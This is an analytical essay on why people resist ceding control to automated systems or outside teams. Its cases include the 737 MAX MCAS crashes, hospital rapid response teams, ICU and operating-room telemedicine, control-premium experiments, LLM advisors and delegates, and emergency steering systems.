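Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash of flight 302 to MCAS, which they said had put the aircraft into an unrecoverable dive. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) describes their report as blaming Boeing alone. The French investigators and the NTSB publicly criticised the Ethiopian report. The NTSB published its own comments because, it said, the Ethiopian authorities had left them out of the final report (NTSB, 2022). Its main complaint was that the Ethiopians had paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

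There is good evidence that better crew performance could have prevented the accidents. The crew on the flight to Jakarta landed safely with the same faulty sensor that Lion Air 610 had the next day, and did so without the guidance the FAA issued later. In simulator sessions in December 2018, the runaway stabiliser procedure solved the problem, and the aircraft stayed controllable as long as pilots kept trimming. The Ethiopian crew apparently restored power to the stabiliser trim although the revised manual said to leave it off. In Lion Air's training records, examiners had noted that the captain needed to improve his teamwork and that the first officer had difficulty with manual flying and situational awareness.

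Those who stress design reply that Boeing relied on pilots to react correctly without testing them under realistic conditions. To assess the danger of MCAS acting by mistake, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator but did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause this, so the test pilots faced no stick shaker or disagreeing instruments. Boeing assumed that a crew would respond at once and could hold the aircraft level with the column alone, and rated the hazard as "major", two categories below "catastrophic". The later simulator sessions showed that pilots could not hold altitude with the column if short trim inputs let the error build up. After two full MCAS movements with no correction, one participant called the force "too heavy".

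The NTSB had already made a large part of this argument in 2019. It found that the three crews had responded in different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions, and that aircraft should limit the consequences of human error. Its later request for more attention to the crew was consistent with those findings. An inquiry needs to cover both the design and the pilots. If it examines only the design, airlines have little reason to improve their training, and if it examines only the pilots, the next crew will fly with the same system. The Indonesian investigators covered both. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that they listed nine contributing factors and treated Boeing as the catalyst rather than the sole cause.

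The evidence about the crews shows that pilots could have prevented the accidents, but not that Boeing had given them an adequate override. A safeguard that requires pilots to diagnose an unfamiliar fault among false alarms, and then take the right steps in the right order, will fail some competent crews, and it failed two of these three. But the Ethiopian report overstates its case if "unrecoverable" means that no crew response could have prevented the dive, since correcting the trim earlier and more fully would have left the crew with much less force to overcome.

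The Lion Air pilots also had no alert to show that the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had intended every MAX to have one, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20% of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. The alert might have helped the crew see that one sensor was causing their many symptoms. It would not have led them directly to the cutout switches, because its checklist called for no action.

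### What Boeing changed

Aviation authorities grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months while Boeing and regulators changed it. In its statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing described three changes to MCAS: it acts only if both sensors agree, it acts only once in response to a false reading, and its movement is limited so that pilots can always overcome it with the column.

Comparing the sensors reduces the chance of a wrong takeover. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each sensor gives a falsely high reading on one flight in 100,000, independently of the other. Under the old design, the conditions for a wrong takeover arise on one flight in 100,000. Under the new one, both sensors must fail on the same flight, which happens once in 10 billion flights, and their false readings must also agree. Real sensors are not fully independent, because a repair shop could make the same mistake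 on both. The comparison also means that on about one flight in 50,000, one sensor will be wrong and MCAS will be unavailable even if the angle of attack really is too high. The change is still worthwhile, because the aircraft seldom needs MCAS and a wrong activation can be disastrous.

Limiting MCAS to one activation makes it far easier to override, though it does not make the first mistake less likely. In the earlier example, the pilot has a 95% chance of fully correcting the single movement, compared with a 26% chance of fully correcting all 26 movements. Any remaining error no longer grows while the crew reads a checklist. But if the aircraft is in real danger of stalling, a pilot who cancels the first activation by mistake may not get a second one.

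The limit on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer protects pilots who have not worked out what is happening. They can keep control by pulling back, which they would do anyway, and this gives them time to find the trim switches or the right procedure. The limit does not reduce the number of wrong takeovers, and it also lets a pilot overpower a correct one. That second problem is less serious for MCAS than for a system such as Auto-GCAS, because Boeing designed MCAS to make the aircraft handle more predictably near a stall, not to perform the recovery for the pilot.

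## Hospital emergency teams and remote doctors

Ward nurses usually know that their hospital has an emergency team, unlike the 737 MAX pilots, whom nobody had told about the system they fought. Nurses whom researchers have interviewed generally value the team, but nurses often call it late. The team takes over only when somebody on the ward calls it, so most resistance consists of not calling. The nurse who decides whether to call can delay the takeover, and so can the doctors already treating the patient, who have more authority to lose.

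### From threshold to bedside

A rapid response system combines a list of warning signs with a team that comes when ward staff report them. The team, which some hospitals call a medical emergency team, typically brings intensive care doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists to patients outside the intensive care unit. Hospitals want the team to come early because signs of deterioration appear at least eight hours before most cardiac arrests in hospital, and only 7% to 26% of patients resuscitated after an arrest survive to leave the hospital, according to *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team* (Beitler, Link and colleagues, 2011).

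At the University Hospital of Bern, the warning signs for calling the medical emergency team include a systolic blood pressure of 90 or less, an oxygen saturation below 90%, and a heart rate below 40 or above 140 (Bachmann, Michimura and colleagues, 2025, *The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation*). Staff can also call the team simply because they are worried. Other hospitals add up points for each abnormal reading and set a total at which staff must get help.

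Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls to 88 at one in the morning. Nobody will know until someone measures it. In *National Survey*, a Spanish survey with 62 responses, 27 respondents said their wards took vital signs only once per shift. Once the nurse has the reading, she may ask a more experienced colleague for an opinion, take blood and give medicines before she calls the doctor on duty, who may be junior and need to ask someone senior.

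The call can go wrong too. In *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* (Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues, 2025), nurses in Ontario said they were unsure whether to phone the team directly or go through the switchboard. One had wanted only to consult the team, but the switchboard operator insisted on announcing an emergency over the loudspeakers. The team may also fail to come. At a Nigerian teaching hospital described in *Development, implementation, and evaluation of a rapid response system*, nobody came to 11 of 95 calls, and the first responder took 13 minutes on average. Those who missed calls said they had been busy with other patients or duties.

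Some hospitals build waiting into the rules. Rihari-Thomas, DiGiacomo and colleagues (2017), in *Clinician Perspectives of Barriers to Effective Implementation of a Rapid Response System*, studied an Australian hospital where the milder warning signs bring two of the ward's own nurses, who have 30 minutes to assess the patient. If they find deterioration, the patient's own medical team, or a duty doctor outside working hours, has another 30 minutes to arrive. Staff call the intensive care team if no doctor has come by then, or if the patient still meets the criteria an hour after treatment. A patient whose treatment fails can therefore wait

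30 + 30 + 60 = 120 minutes

for the intensive care team while everybody keeps to the time limits. Staff may skip ahead if they are worried or the patient's life is in danger, but that takes confidence, which the most junior staff often lack.

### Going behind the doctor's back

Fitzgerald and colleagues conducted online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with six nurses from general medical wards at one Ontario hospital. The nurses had between eight months and 13 years of experience. They knew most of the official criteria for calling the emergency team and said they trusted it. They hesitated to call mainly because of what other people would think.

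One nurse said it was hard to call the emergency team after the treating doctor had told her to do nothing. She wondered, "am I going behind your back here". Another said that calling meant claiming her own assessment was better than the doctor's. A third had suggested calling the team when a patient was not improving, and the doctors at the bedside replied, "we've got this". She thought they felt ownership of the patient's care and would take a call as a sign of distrust.

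The nurses also feared criticism for a needless call. A junior nurse worried that the team would arrive and find something she could have managed herself. This fear had some basis, since staff had reprimanded nurses for calling the wrong team. Other nurses hesitated because they had heard over the loudspeakers that the team was busy elsewhere. The interviewer belonged to the hospital's emergency team, and three of the six participants knew this, so they may have spoken more kindly of the team than they would have to a stranger.

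Junior doctors face a similar problem when they need to call for more help. Rihari-Thomas and colleagues held six focus groups in 2014 with 21 doctors and 13 nurses. The rules required an experienced doctor to lead the response to the more serious warning signs, but junior doctors said they were often the first to arrive and sometimes the only ones. They felt anxious and out of their depth. The nurses said these doctors were still reluctant to call for more help because they feared looking incompetent and, at night, angering specialists by waking them for nothing. One nurse said junior doctors would eventually call if she kept pushing, but that inexperienced nurses found it hard to push.

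Neither study can show how common these experiences are, but they also occur at other hospitals. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 interview, focus-group and observation studies from seven countries, with 599 participants. The barriers to escalation included fear, hierarchy, conflict between professions and overconfidence. However, ten of the 18 studies included only nurses, so much of what researchers know about the treating doctors' motives comes from people who disagreed with them.

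### Lost authority and lost time

When a nurse asks the treating doctor before calling the emergency team, the doctor has a chance to refuse, which protects the doctor's authority. But asking also delays the team, even if the doctor agrees as soon as the nurse reaches them.

The Ontario interviews help to separate the two. The doctors who said "we've got this" did not want the team, even though they were already in the room and nobody had lost time looking for them. At night, doctors covering for absent colleagues did not know the patients and had to consult their seniors, which one nurse said "seemingly takes forever", so nurses sometimes went straight to the emergency team. Perceived delay usually makes operators resist a takeover, but here it led nurses to ask for one, because leaving control with the covering doctors was slower.

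Faster ways to reach the doctor on duty would therefore shorten the wait at night but do little about doctors who are present and confident. It is also unclear why those doctors refused. They may have been defending their authority, or they may have had good reason to think that the treatment was about to work. The first explanation would match the fighter pilots' resistance if losing authority to people is like losing it to machines. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite earlier research in which some doctors felt that a call implied they could not manage the patient, which suggests a concern for authority or reputation. Other doctors in that research objected that junior colleagues lost a chance to learn.

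Nurses also lose authority, although they are the ones who call the team. Some in the Ontario study felt that the team took complete control when it arrived, and they disliked having a smaller part in the patient's care. One described herself as in the back seat, but added that the team still listened to her. Their objection was milder than the doctors', and none of the six gave it as the main reason for calling late.

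The habit of asking permission comes more from custom than from written rules. In the Spanish survey, all but four of the 62 respondents said that nurses could call the team without permission. Three said that nurses could call only when the responsible doctor was unavailable, and one said that only doctors could call. Beitler and colleagues describe an older custom in which a problem passes from junior nurse to senior nurse to junior doctor to senior doctor, a chain that does not include the emergency team.

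### How often calls are late, and how much harm that does

Bachmann and colleagues examined every patient for whom ward staff in Bern called the emergency team between January 2012 and May 2019, counting only each patient's first call. Of 3,214 patients, 1,604 (49.9%) had already met the criteria for calling the team at least once in the 24 hours before the call. Some of these readings may have been brief abnormalities that resolved on their own. But staff often failed to record breathing rate and level of consciousness, so the researchers probably missed some early signs.

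The figure also leaves out patients for whom nobody called. Beitler and colleagues cite MERIT, a large randomised study of emergency teams that included such patients. Staff had called the team for only 41% of patients who met the criteria more than 15 minutes before a cardiac arrest or other serious event.

In Bern, each hour between the first abnormal reading and the call went with 3% higher odds of dying within 30 days, after the researchers allowed for age, cancer and whether the patient had come for surgery. That adds up over a long delay. Ten hours would multiply the odds by

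1.03¹⁰ = 1.34.

For a patient with a 20% risk of death if staff called at once, this would mean a risk of about 25%.

The delay may not have caused all, or even most, of the difference. Bachmann and colleagues had a standard measure of how ill patients were only for those who went to intensive care, so patients whose calls came late may have been sicker in ways the statistics did not capture. Staff may also hold back when a patient has refused resuscitation or is expected to die. And the study could include only patients who eventually had a call. Patients whose blood pressure recovered after ward treatment never entered the data, so those with long delays were disproportionately patients for whom ward treatment had failed. However, a dramatic collapse brings an immediate call and often ends in death, which biases the comparison in the other direction by making prompt calls look worse than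 they are.

A Swedish study that Fitzgerald and colleagues cite shows that such comparisons can mislead. Among nearly 13,000 patients whose hearts stopped in hospital, those whom an emergency team had already seen were less likely to survive for 30 days. The researchers thought these patients had probably been more severely ill.

A textbook chapter, *The Impact of Delayed Rapid Response System Activation* (2025), cites several studies in which patients who met the criteria for calling the team but waited more than 15 minutes for it were more likely to die. It infers that the system saves lives. That goes further than the evidence allows, because Beitler and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 17 studies, with more than 400,000 patients, that found no overall fall in adult deaths after hospitals introduced teams. Supporters reply that ward staff called those teams too seldom or too late.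 That is plausible, but it makes the benefit hard to test.

Delay still probably harms some patients. At Bellevue Hospital in New York, where Beitler and colleagues worked, the team gave oxygen in 63% of its calls and inserted a breathing tube in 16%. A patient who cannot breathe properly cannot safely wait two hours. It is unclear how many of the late calls in studies like the one in Bern involved such patients.

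### Remote doctors with as much authority as the bedside allows

In intensive care telemedicine, a specialist in an office watches patients' monitors and speaks to the ward by video. The specialist may be able to order treatment, so someone has to decide whose orders to follow. In *Association of telemedicine for remote monitoring* (Thomas, Lucke and colleagues, 2009), the bedside doctors made that decision.

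The study covered six intensive care units at five hospitals in one American health system. Two remote specialists were on duty 19 hours a day, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers compared 2,034 patients treated before the service began with 2,108 treated afterwards. Local doctors gave the remote team full authority to treat 655 of the later patients, or 31%. For the other 69%, the remote team could intervene only if the patient's life was in danger.

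One explanation for this is that doctors were reluctant to share authority. Four of the six units were "open", meaning any doctor could admit and treat patients there without involving an intensive care specialist. *The effect of telemedicine in critically ill patients* explains that in a "closed" unit, such a specialist must take over every patient's care or at least be consulted. Doctors in the open units were therefore being asked to hand authority to specialists they had not previously been required to involve.

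But the local doctors also had a practical reason to limit the remote doctors' authority. Kim points out in *Does remote ICU monitoring improve mortality and length of stay?* that the remote doctors could not see local doctors' orders or progress notes in real time, and that the notes had to be faxed daily. A remote doctor with full authority could have changed a treatment without knowing why the bedside doctor had chosen it. Checking whether doctors delegated more once both sides could see the same notes would help separate the two explanations.

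The study found no benefit from telemedicine, though Kim considers the study's limitations too serious for a firm conclusion. If remote staff are allowed to act for most patients only in a crisis, they have little chance to prevent one. Later results were better. UMass Medical School's *Remote electronic monitoring helps critically ill patients* (2011) reports a study in which units with telemedicine had fewer deaths, fewer preventable complications and shorter stays. *Telemedicine Intervention Improves ICU Outcomes* (Sadaka, Palagiri and colleagues, 2013) reports that intensive care deaths at a community hospital fell from 7.9% to 3.8%, although patients were about equally ill before and after the change.

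Sadaka and colleagues compared two periods, so other improvements at the hospital could account for part of the fall. Wider authority may not have been responsible for the better results, since a remote doctor can also help by noticing a problem and telling the nurse.

In other services, the bedside staff decide when to call the remote doctor. *The Case for Telemedicine-Enhanced Nighttime Staffing in a Neuro-ICU* describes a unit for patients with brain and nerve conditions that switched to telemedicine support at night. Staff used the mobile video equipment a median of 10.5 times a month, or about once every three nights. The count doesn't show whether they called every time they needed help or sometimes decided not to bother the remote doctor.

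### A control tower for operating theatres

The Anesthesiology Control Tower at Washington University in St. Louis has less authority than any of these services. Clinicians in a separate room monitor many operations at once, and software alerts them to possible problems. They pass on the alerts that seem important, with advice, to the anaesthetists in the operating theatre, who are free to ignore both.

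In *Anesthesiology Control Tower—Feasibility Assessment to Support Translation (ACTFAST)*, Murray-Torres, Casarella and colleagues (2019) interviewed four senior anaesthetists and six nurse anaesthetists who might receive the tower's advice, before the service began. They asked the participants to imagine the tower contacting them in six situations, five of them clinical. At least eight of the ten thought the advice useful or potentially useful in each clinical situation.

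Many of the same people still thought the tower conflicted, or could conflict, with their professional autonomy. Several feared it would make the department less attractive to good staff. They also expected that even an accurate alert could do harm by distracting them from the patient at a bad moment. Some doubted the tower's staff would understand a patient's needs as well as they did, and expected to have to stop and explain the case.

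Murray-Torres and colleagues interpret part of this as reactance, a negative response to a threat to one's freedom of choice. The interviews partly support this interpretation, because the participants objected to the arrangement even though they found its advice useful and could refuse it. Delay and missing information explain this objection less well than they explain the behaviour of a doctor who thinks the outside team is wrong. But interviews with ten people imagining a service are weak evidence of how clinicians behave during an operation, and several of the complaints were about extra work.

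The worry about needless alerts was well founded. When clinicians tested the tower's software, they judged only 27% of the first version's alerts to be significant or potentially significant. Changes to the software raised the share to between 56% and 73%. The researchers responded to the concerns about autonomy and professional roles by adding nurse anaesthetists to a tower they had planned to staff only with doctors. They did not test whether this made the advice more welcome.

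Two randomised trials followed. A pilot, *An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures*, looked at whether patients were too cold or had high blood sugar after surgery. 2 Minute Medicine's *ACTFAST-3 intraoperative telemedicine program not associated with improved perioperative outcomes* reports the disappointing result. *Protocol for the Effectiveness of an Anesthesiology Control Tower System* describes the main trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 58 operating theatres each day either to receive the tower's support or to work as usual.

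*Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's main results. Across 71,927 operations, the tower had no significant effect on deaths within 30 days, respiratory failure, kidney injury or delirium. This should not be attributed to resistance, because the tower passed on alerts about only some 2,000 of the roughly 35,000 patients in the theatres it supported. Even if anaesthetists had acted on every alert, the outcomes might have changed little. The trial does suggest that the anaesthetists who doubted they needed a control tower had good reason.

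### What makes ward staff readier to call

Bellevue Hospital designed its emergency team, introduced in 2006, so that staff would be less reluctant to call it. The leader was a senior trainee doctor whom nurses already knew as the head of the cardiac arrest team. Beitler and colleagues thought an unfamiliar senior specialist might have discouraged nurses from calling in borderline cases. The hospital also repeatedly told staff to call whenever they judged it necessary, even if the patient's vital signs were normal, and promised that nobody would be punished for calling.

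Nurses made 85% of the 855 calls to Bellevue's emergency team in the first three years. Staff gave worry or a patient not looking right as a reason for 47% of calls, and 43% of calls involved none of the vital-sign criteria. Deaths in the hospital fell from 15.50 to 13.74 per 1,000 discharges, and cardiac arrests outside intensive care fell by half. The team received 10.8 calls per 1,000 discharges, a higher rate than in most earlier studies that had found no benefit.

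This is encouraging, but it compares two periods at a single hospital. Bellevue's senior doctors were on salaries and already used to sharing responsibility for patients, so they may have had less to lose than doctors elsewhere. The hospital also made all its changes together, so the comparison cannot show how much the familiar leader contributed. *Emergency critical care*, a review, cites research that found no relationship between a team's make-up and its patients' outcomes. That finding does not settle whether a familiar leader helps, because a team can have the usual mix of professions and still be led by a stranger.

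The case for letting nurses call on their own judgement is stronger, because the results of such calls can be seen. In Bern, "concern" was the most common reason for calling, given in 951 of the 3,214 calls. About 34% of these patients then went to intensive or intermediate care, compared with 56% of patients in the other calls. Even if every "concern" call that left the patient on the ward had been unnecessary, the team would have made about two wasted trips for each patient who needed a higher level of care. That seems acceptable, and the true number must be lower because the team can also treat patients on the ward.

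When mandatory criteria require a nurse to call the emergency team at a given threshold, the call no longer implies that the doctor's treatment has failed. O'Neill and colleagues list this kind of "license to escalate" among the things that help staff to call. According to *Emergency critical care*, mature, dedicated teams with mandatory calling reported the best results, although hospitals that enforce such a rule may well be better organised in other ways.

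The rule can produce many calls. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* describes a 450-bed Californian hospital where staff had to call the team for any patient not receiving palliative care who showed at least two of eight warning signs. They made 88.2 calls per 1,000 admissions, about eight times Bellevue's rate. That is three to four calls a day. A hospital needs enough staff on the team to handle them, because otherwise the team will often be busy, and the Ontario nurses held back from calling when they thought the team was busy.

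Staff do not always call the emergency team, even when the rules require it. In one study of serious incidents, cited by O'Neill and colleagues, staff had strictly followed the protocol in only 8% of cases. At the Australian hospital, staff negotiated informally about when to call despite the written rules. Each month, Bellevue's managers reviewed every cardiac arrest outside intensive care and told the staff involved how they could have used the team. This probably did more to encourage calls than the written criteria alone.

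An automatic alert means the nurse no longer has to decide whether to call for help. Chua, Azimirad and Chia (2025), in *Effects of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alert and Trigger Systems*, note the growing use of systems that notify staff other than the bedside nurse. None of the 62 respondents to the Spanish survey had an alarm that went directly to the emergency team. Such an alarm would spare the nurse from bypassing colleagues, but it would miss patients who worry an experienced nurse while their readings are still normal.

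The main objection to mandatory and automatic calls is that ward staff will lose the ability to manage sick patients themselves. The Australian hospital sent the patient's own doctors first, partly so that they would keep their skills. But this sometimes left frightened junior doctors alone with deteriorating patients, which was a poor way for them to learn and even worse for the patients. Fitzgerald and colleagues also cite evidence that early warning scores and emergency teams can improve nurses' ability to recognise and respond to deterioration. The effect on skills probably depends largely on what happens after the team arrives. Ward staff who keep treating the patient beside the specialists can learn from the call, and they also keep some of the control that the Ontario nurses disliked losing.

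## Experiments on the value people place on control

When a doctor keeps an emergency team away, interviews on the ward cannot easily show whether the doctor is protecting their authority or has good reason to trust the treatment. Experimenters can separate these explanations better by asking people how likely each option is to succeed, then offering a choice in which keeping control costs money. Many people accept a small cost, though some will pay nothing. People give up control more readily if they can keep a little of it. But in a driving simulator, drivers interfered with a system they had good reason to welcome, which suggests that resistance also comes from something faster than a preference.

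### What people pay to keep a decision

The intrinsic value of the right to decide is what it is worth to someone beyond any better results it brings. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed a way to measure it in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. They find the terms on which a person is indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it, then measure how much that person values the gamble from each option when no decision is attached. If the gamble from keeping the decision is worth less, the difference is what the person gave up in order to decide. The large majority of participants valued the right to decide for its own sake.

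Researchers who repeated the experiment in France and Japan found the same preference. Neither a wish for power over others nor for independence from them seemed to explain it. In experiments with teams, teams that agreed smoothly valued keeping control of the decision much less than individuals did, while teams that argued valued it very highly.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) used a simpler design to measure the control premium, which is the money a person will give up to keep control of their own earnings. The 108 participants, mostly students, came to a laboratory at the University of Delaware. In the main version, each participant looked at ten logic questions that she would answer later and ten that an anonymous partner would answer. She had 15 seconds with each question, then estimated the chance that it would be answered correctly. She then made ten choices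 between a bet that paid $20 if she answered a particular question correctly and a bet that paid $20 if her partner answered a different one correctly. The screen showed her earlier estimates but not the questions.

Suppose, as an invented example, that she gave herself a 50% chance and her partner 55%. On average, the bet on herself is worth

0.50 × $20 = $10,

and the bet on her partner is worth

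0.55 × $20 = $11.

If she bets on herself, she gives up $1 to keep control. Suppose that in another choice she rates her own chance of success at 50% and her partner's at 60%, and she bets on him. Keeping control would have meant giving up $2, so the researchers estimate that she values it at $1.50, the midpoint between the amount she accepted and the amount she refused.

The average price by this method was $1.19. A stricter method, which sets the price at zero for anyone who never took the worse bet, gives $0.62. These amounts are 15% and 8% of what participants could expect to earn from the bets. Participants differed widely. Of the 69 whose choices fitted a consistent price, 18 had a positive price under the stricter method, 45 had a price of zero, and 6 had a negative one, meaning they would pay to avoid relying on themselves.

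Overconfidence had a larger effect than the control premium, even though the experiment was designed to detect the wish for control. Participants bet on themselves in 59.9% of 813 choices. People with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have done so half the time, because each question was equally likely to appear on either side. If participants had always taken the bet they rated higher, the figure would have been 56.3%. So roughly two-thirds of the excess over 50% came from participants overestimating their own chances, and one-third from wanting control.

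That division may understate the wish for control, because the same wish can distort the estimates. Owens and colleagues rewarded accurate estimates by paying participants either for their own answer or by a random draw, and a higher estimate made payment for their own answer more likely. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* reports that people facing this kind of method overstate their own chances by 18% because they want control. A participant who thought she had a 50% chance would then report 59%. If she chose to bet on herself rather than on her partner, who had a 55% chance, the researchers would record that the choice cost her nothing, although by her real belief it cost her $1.

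People may also prefer to bet on themselves because they know less about the partner. To test this, Owens and colleagues gave some participants the partner's own estimate, and gave others that estimate plus the partner's score on an earlier quiz and the share of previous participants who had answered the question correctly. The results conflict. The average individual price, by the midpoint method, rose from $0.82 with the least information to $1.55 with the most. But across all choices, participants with the least information bet on themselves 4.4 percentage points more often than their estimates implied, compared with 0.4 points for those with the most. The researchers attribute this drop to a few people in the best-informed group who repeatedly bet on the partner against their own estimates. Because that group had only 26 people, the researchers' conclusion that the premium is distinct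 from a dislike of uncertainty is plausible but not secure.

The premium mattered most when the two bets were nearly equal. When participants' estimates for the two bets were within 10 points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, 12 points more than the estimates implied. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, nearly everyone took the better bet. A clear difference in ability should therefore overcome most people's reluctance to hand over control, as long as they can see the difference.

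People may see the tradeoff less clearly without the numbers. A separate group of 22 participants looked at pairs of questions and chose without estimating any chances, and they bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) compares that figure with the 56.4% that beliefs would predict, apparently combining this group's choices with the other participants' estimates. This comparison is looser but closer to ordinary life, because an operator deciding whether to call for help hardly ever has both probabilities on a screen.

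### An algorithm that people can adjust

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people are more willing to use software if they share control with it. In earlier work, the researchers had found that most people chose an algorithm's forecasts if they knew nothing about its performance. After seeing it make mistakes, people were much more likely to prefer human forecasts, even if they had watched it beat the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

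In the first of three new experiments, 288 participants predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. They had nine facts about each student and could use a statistical model's forecasts, which they knew were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers divided them into four groups:

- One group had to use either the model's forecasts alone or their own alone.
- Another could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles if they chose the model.
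- Another could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts if they chose it.
- The last saw every forecast and used it as much or as little as they liked.

Participants earned a $5 bonus if their average error was 5 percentiles or less, and $1 less for each additional 5 percentiles of error. Those who used the model would earn $2 if it performed as described. Participants who could make limited changes were considerably more likely to choose the model than those who had to use it unchanged or not at all, and they forecast better as a result.

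When Dietvorst and colleagues varied the size of the permitted adjustment in a second experiment, it made surprisingly little difference to how attractive people found the model. If people had wanted to correct the model's mistakes, more room for changes should have made it more attractive. They concluded that people wanted some control over the forecast rather than as much as possible. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied, had a higher opinion of it, and were more likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts. Limiting their adjustments hardly reduced their satisfaction and led to better forecasts in the long run.

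*Don't patronize me!* suggests that a "preference for authorship", a desire to have contributed to the result, could explain both these results and the delegation games. Even a small contribution may be enough. This explanation fits the second experiment well but the control premium less well, unless people value having any control much more than having additional control.

Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people preferred another participant's forecasts when they could change them. This supports the idea that losing authority to a person has similar effects to losing it to a machine. But the researchers explain the result differently, suggesting that people expected both sources to make mistakes.

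Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement, and among experienced forecasters. The finding contradicts the earlier work less than it seems to, because people in those studies were also willing to use an algorithm they had not seen fail. The exception for experienced forecasters matters more in emergencies, because operators are also experienced and would have to give up their own judgement.

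### AI agents that act or advise

People have shown a similar preference for keeping the final say in experiments with large language models. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people bargain over coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately knew what each colour was worth to them. A player might offer seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two would accept or decline. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An Advisor suggested a move before the player acted, a Coach commented on the player's own idea, and a Delegate made the move itself. Players could ignore the AI and act alone on any turn.

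The Advisor was the favourite of 44% of participants and the Delegate of 19%, but only the groups with access to the Delegate made significantly larger total gains. The AI's offers created more joint value than human offers in all three games, but players using the Advisor or Coach often changed, overrode or ignored them. These players lost more by spoiling good proposals than they gained by vetoing bad ones.

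This does not cleanly measure how much players valued control, because they may have doubted that the Delegate would do better. They may also have given up little of their own money by avoiding it, since much of the benefit went to other people. Delegation raised gains by 21.6% for players who were not using the AI, but there was only suggestive evidence that it helped the person delegating.

People also say they would pay to hand work over. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reported how much they would pay for AI agents to help with various tasks. The median monthly amount ranged from $2 for mental health and emotional support to $8.99 for help at work. Participants who trusted AI more, or who preferred more automation, were more likely to say they would pay for a one-off service, but they did not offer larger amounts. These are stated intentions about everyday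 tasks, but they suggest that some people value relief from work more than keeping control.

### Drivers who fight the wheel

Nobody in these experiments had to decide in an instant, but *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) tested 48 drivers who had about one second to respond. The drivers, all in their twenties or aged 30, travelled at a constant 60 km/h in a simulator. A pedestrian, deer or vehicle came out from the right and stopped in their lane, and the car steered left around it. The researchers had told them to keep their hands on the wheel and said the system would always help them avoid the obstacle.

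There were 16 drivers in each of three groups. For one group, the car ignored the driver's steering during the manoeuvre, although the driver could still feel a motor turning the wheel. In the other two groups, the wheel stayed connected to the car, so a driver who pushed against the motor changed the car's path. The motor's turning force grew in proportion to the gap between the wheel's position and the angle the system wanted. If a driver held the wheel half a radian (29 degrees) away from that angle, the softer motor would push back with

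5.96 × 0.5 = 3.0 newton metres,

and the stiffer one with

18.46 × 0.5 = 9.2 newton metres.

Each driver faced eight obstacles while the system worked properly. In the final trial, the system either failed to steer around an obstacle or swerved into the oncoming lane for no reason. The table shows how often the drivers crashed.

| Steering wheel | System worked properly | System failed to act | System swerved for no reason |
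|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Connected, stiff | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Connected, soft | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The best evidence that drivers interfered comes from comparing the disconnected wheel with the soft one. The motor settings were the same, so the wheel felt similar to both groups, but only the soft wheel let the driver disturb the manoeuvre. Drivers with the soft wheel had little reason to resist on purpose, because they expected the system to act, the obstacle was real, and one second left hardly any time to object to losing control. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that startled drivers tend to fight any steering intervention, and a reflex is the most natural explanation.

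The researchers did not measure the reflex directly, for example by recording when the drivers' muscles tensed. They also did not test anyone driving with their hands off the wheel, so the weight and stiffness of the drivers' arms may have caused some of the interference, and the softer motor's weakness may have caused some of the crashes.

Drivers may have acted by choice a moment later. Some drivers with the stiff wheel said that the takeover was sudden and uncomfortable and that the system was too aggressive. A few of their cars swung beyond the edge of the road. The researchers suggest that these drivers first fought the wheel, then saw the obstacle and let go, which released the motor's full force. Drivers with the stiff wheel also returned to their lane sooner, in 3.07 seconds on average, compared with about 3.3 in the other groups. The researchers suggest that discomfort made them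 hurry, but the stronger motor could have produced that difference on its own.

The soft wheel was much better when the system swerved for no reason. Drivers with the stiff wheel reported that they had recognised the fault but could not overpower the motor in time. If a crash is equally bad in either case and *q* is the share of takeovers that are wrong, the soft wheel prevents more crashes than the stiff one when

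q × (7/8 − 3/8) > (1 − q) × (29/128 − 6/128).

This requires *q* to be more than about 26%. Even an accurate system can exceed that when real emergencies are rare. In the earlier invented example, about half of the takeovers were wrong. The threshold is very uncertain because only eight drivers in each group experienced the false swerve.

These results bear on a debate among de Winter and colleagues about whether drivers and cars should share control or trade it, in driving in general. One argued for sharing control through a connected steering wheel that guides the driver with forces, because it keeps the driver involved and able to catch errors. Another argued that road safety would improve most if the driver and car handed full control back and forth. They eventually agreed that sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading in simple ones.

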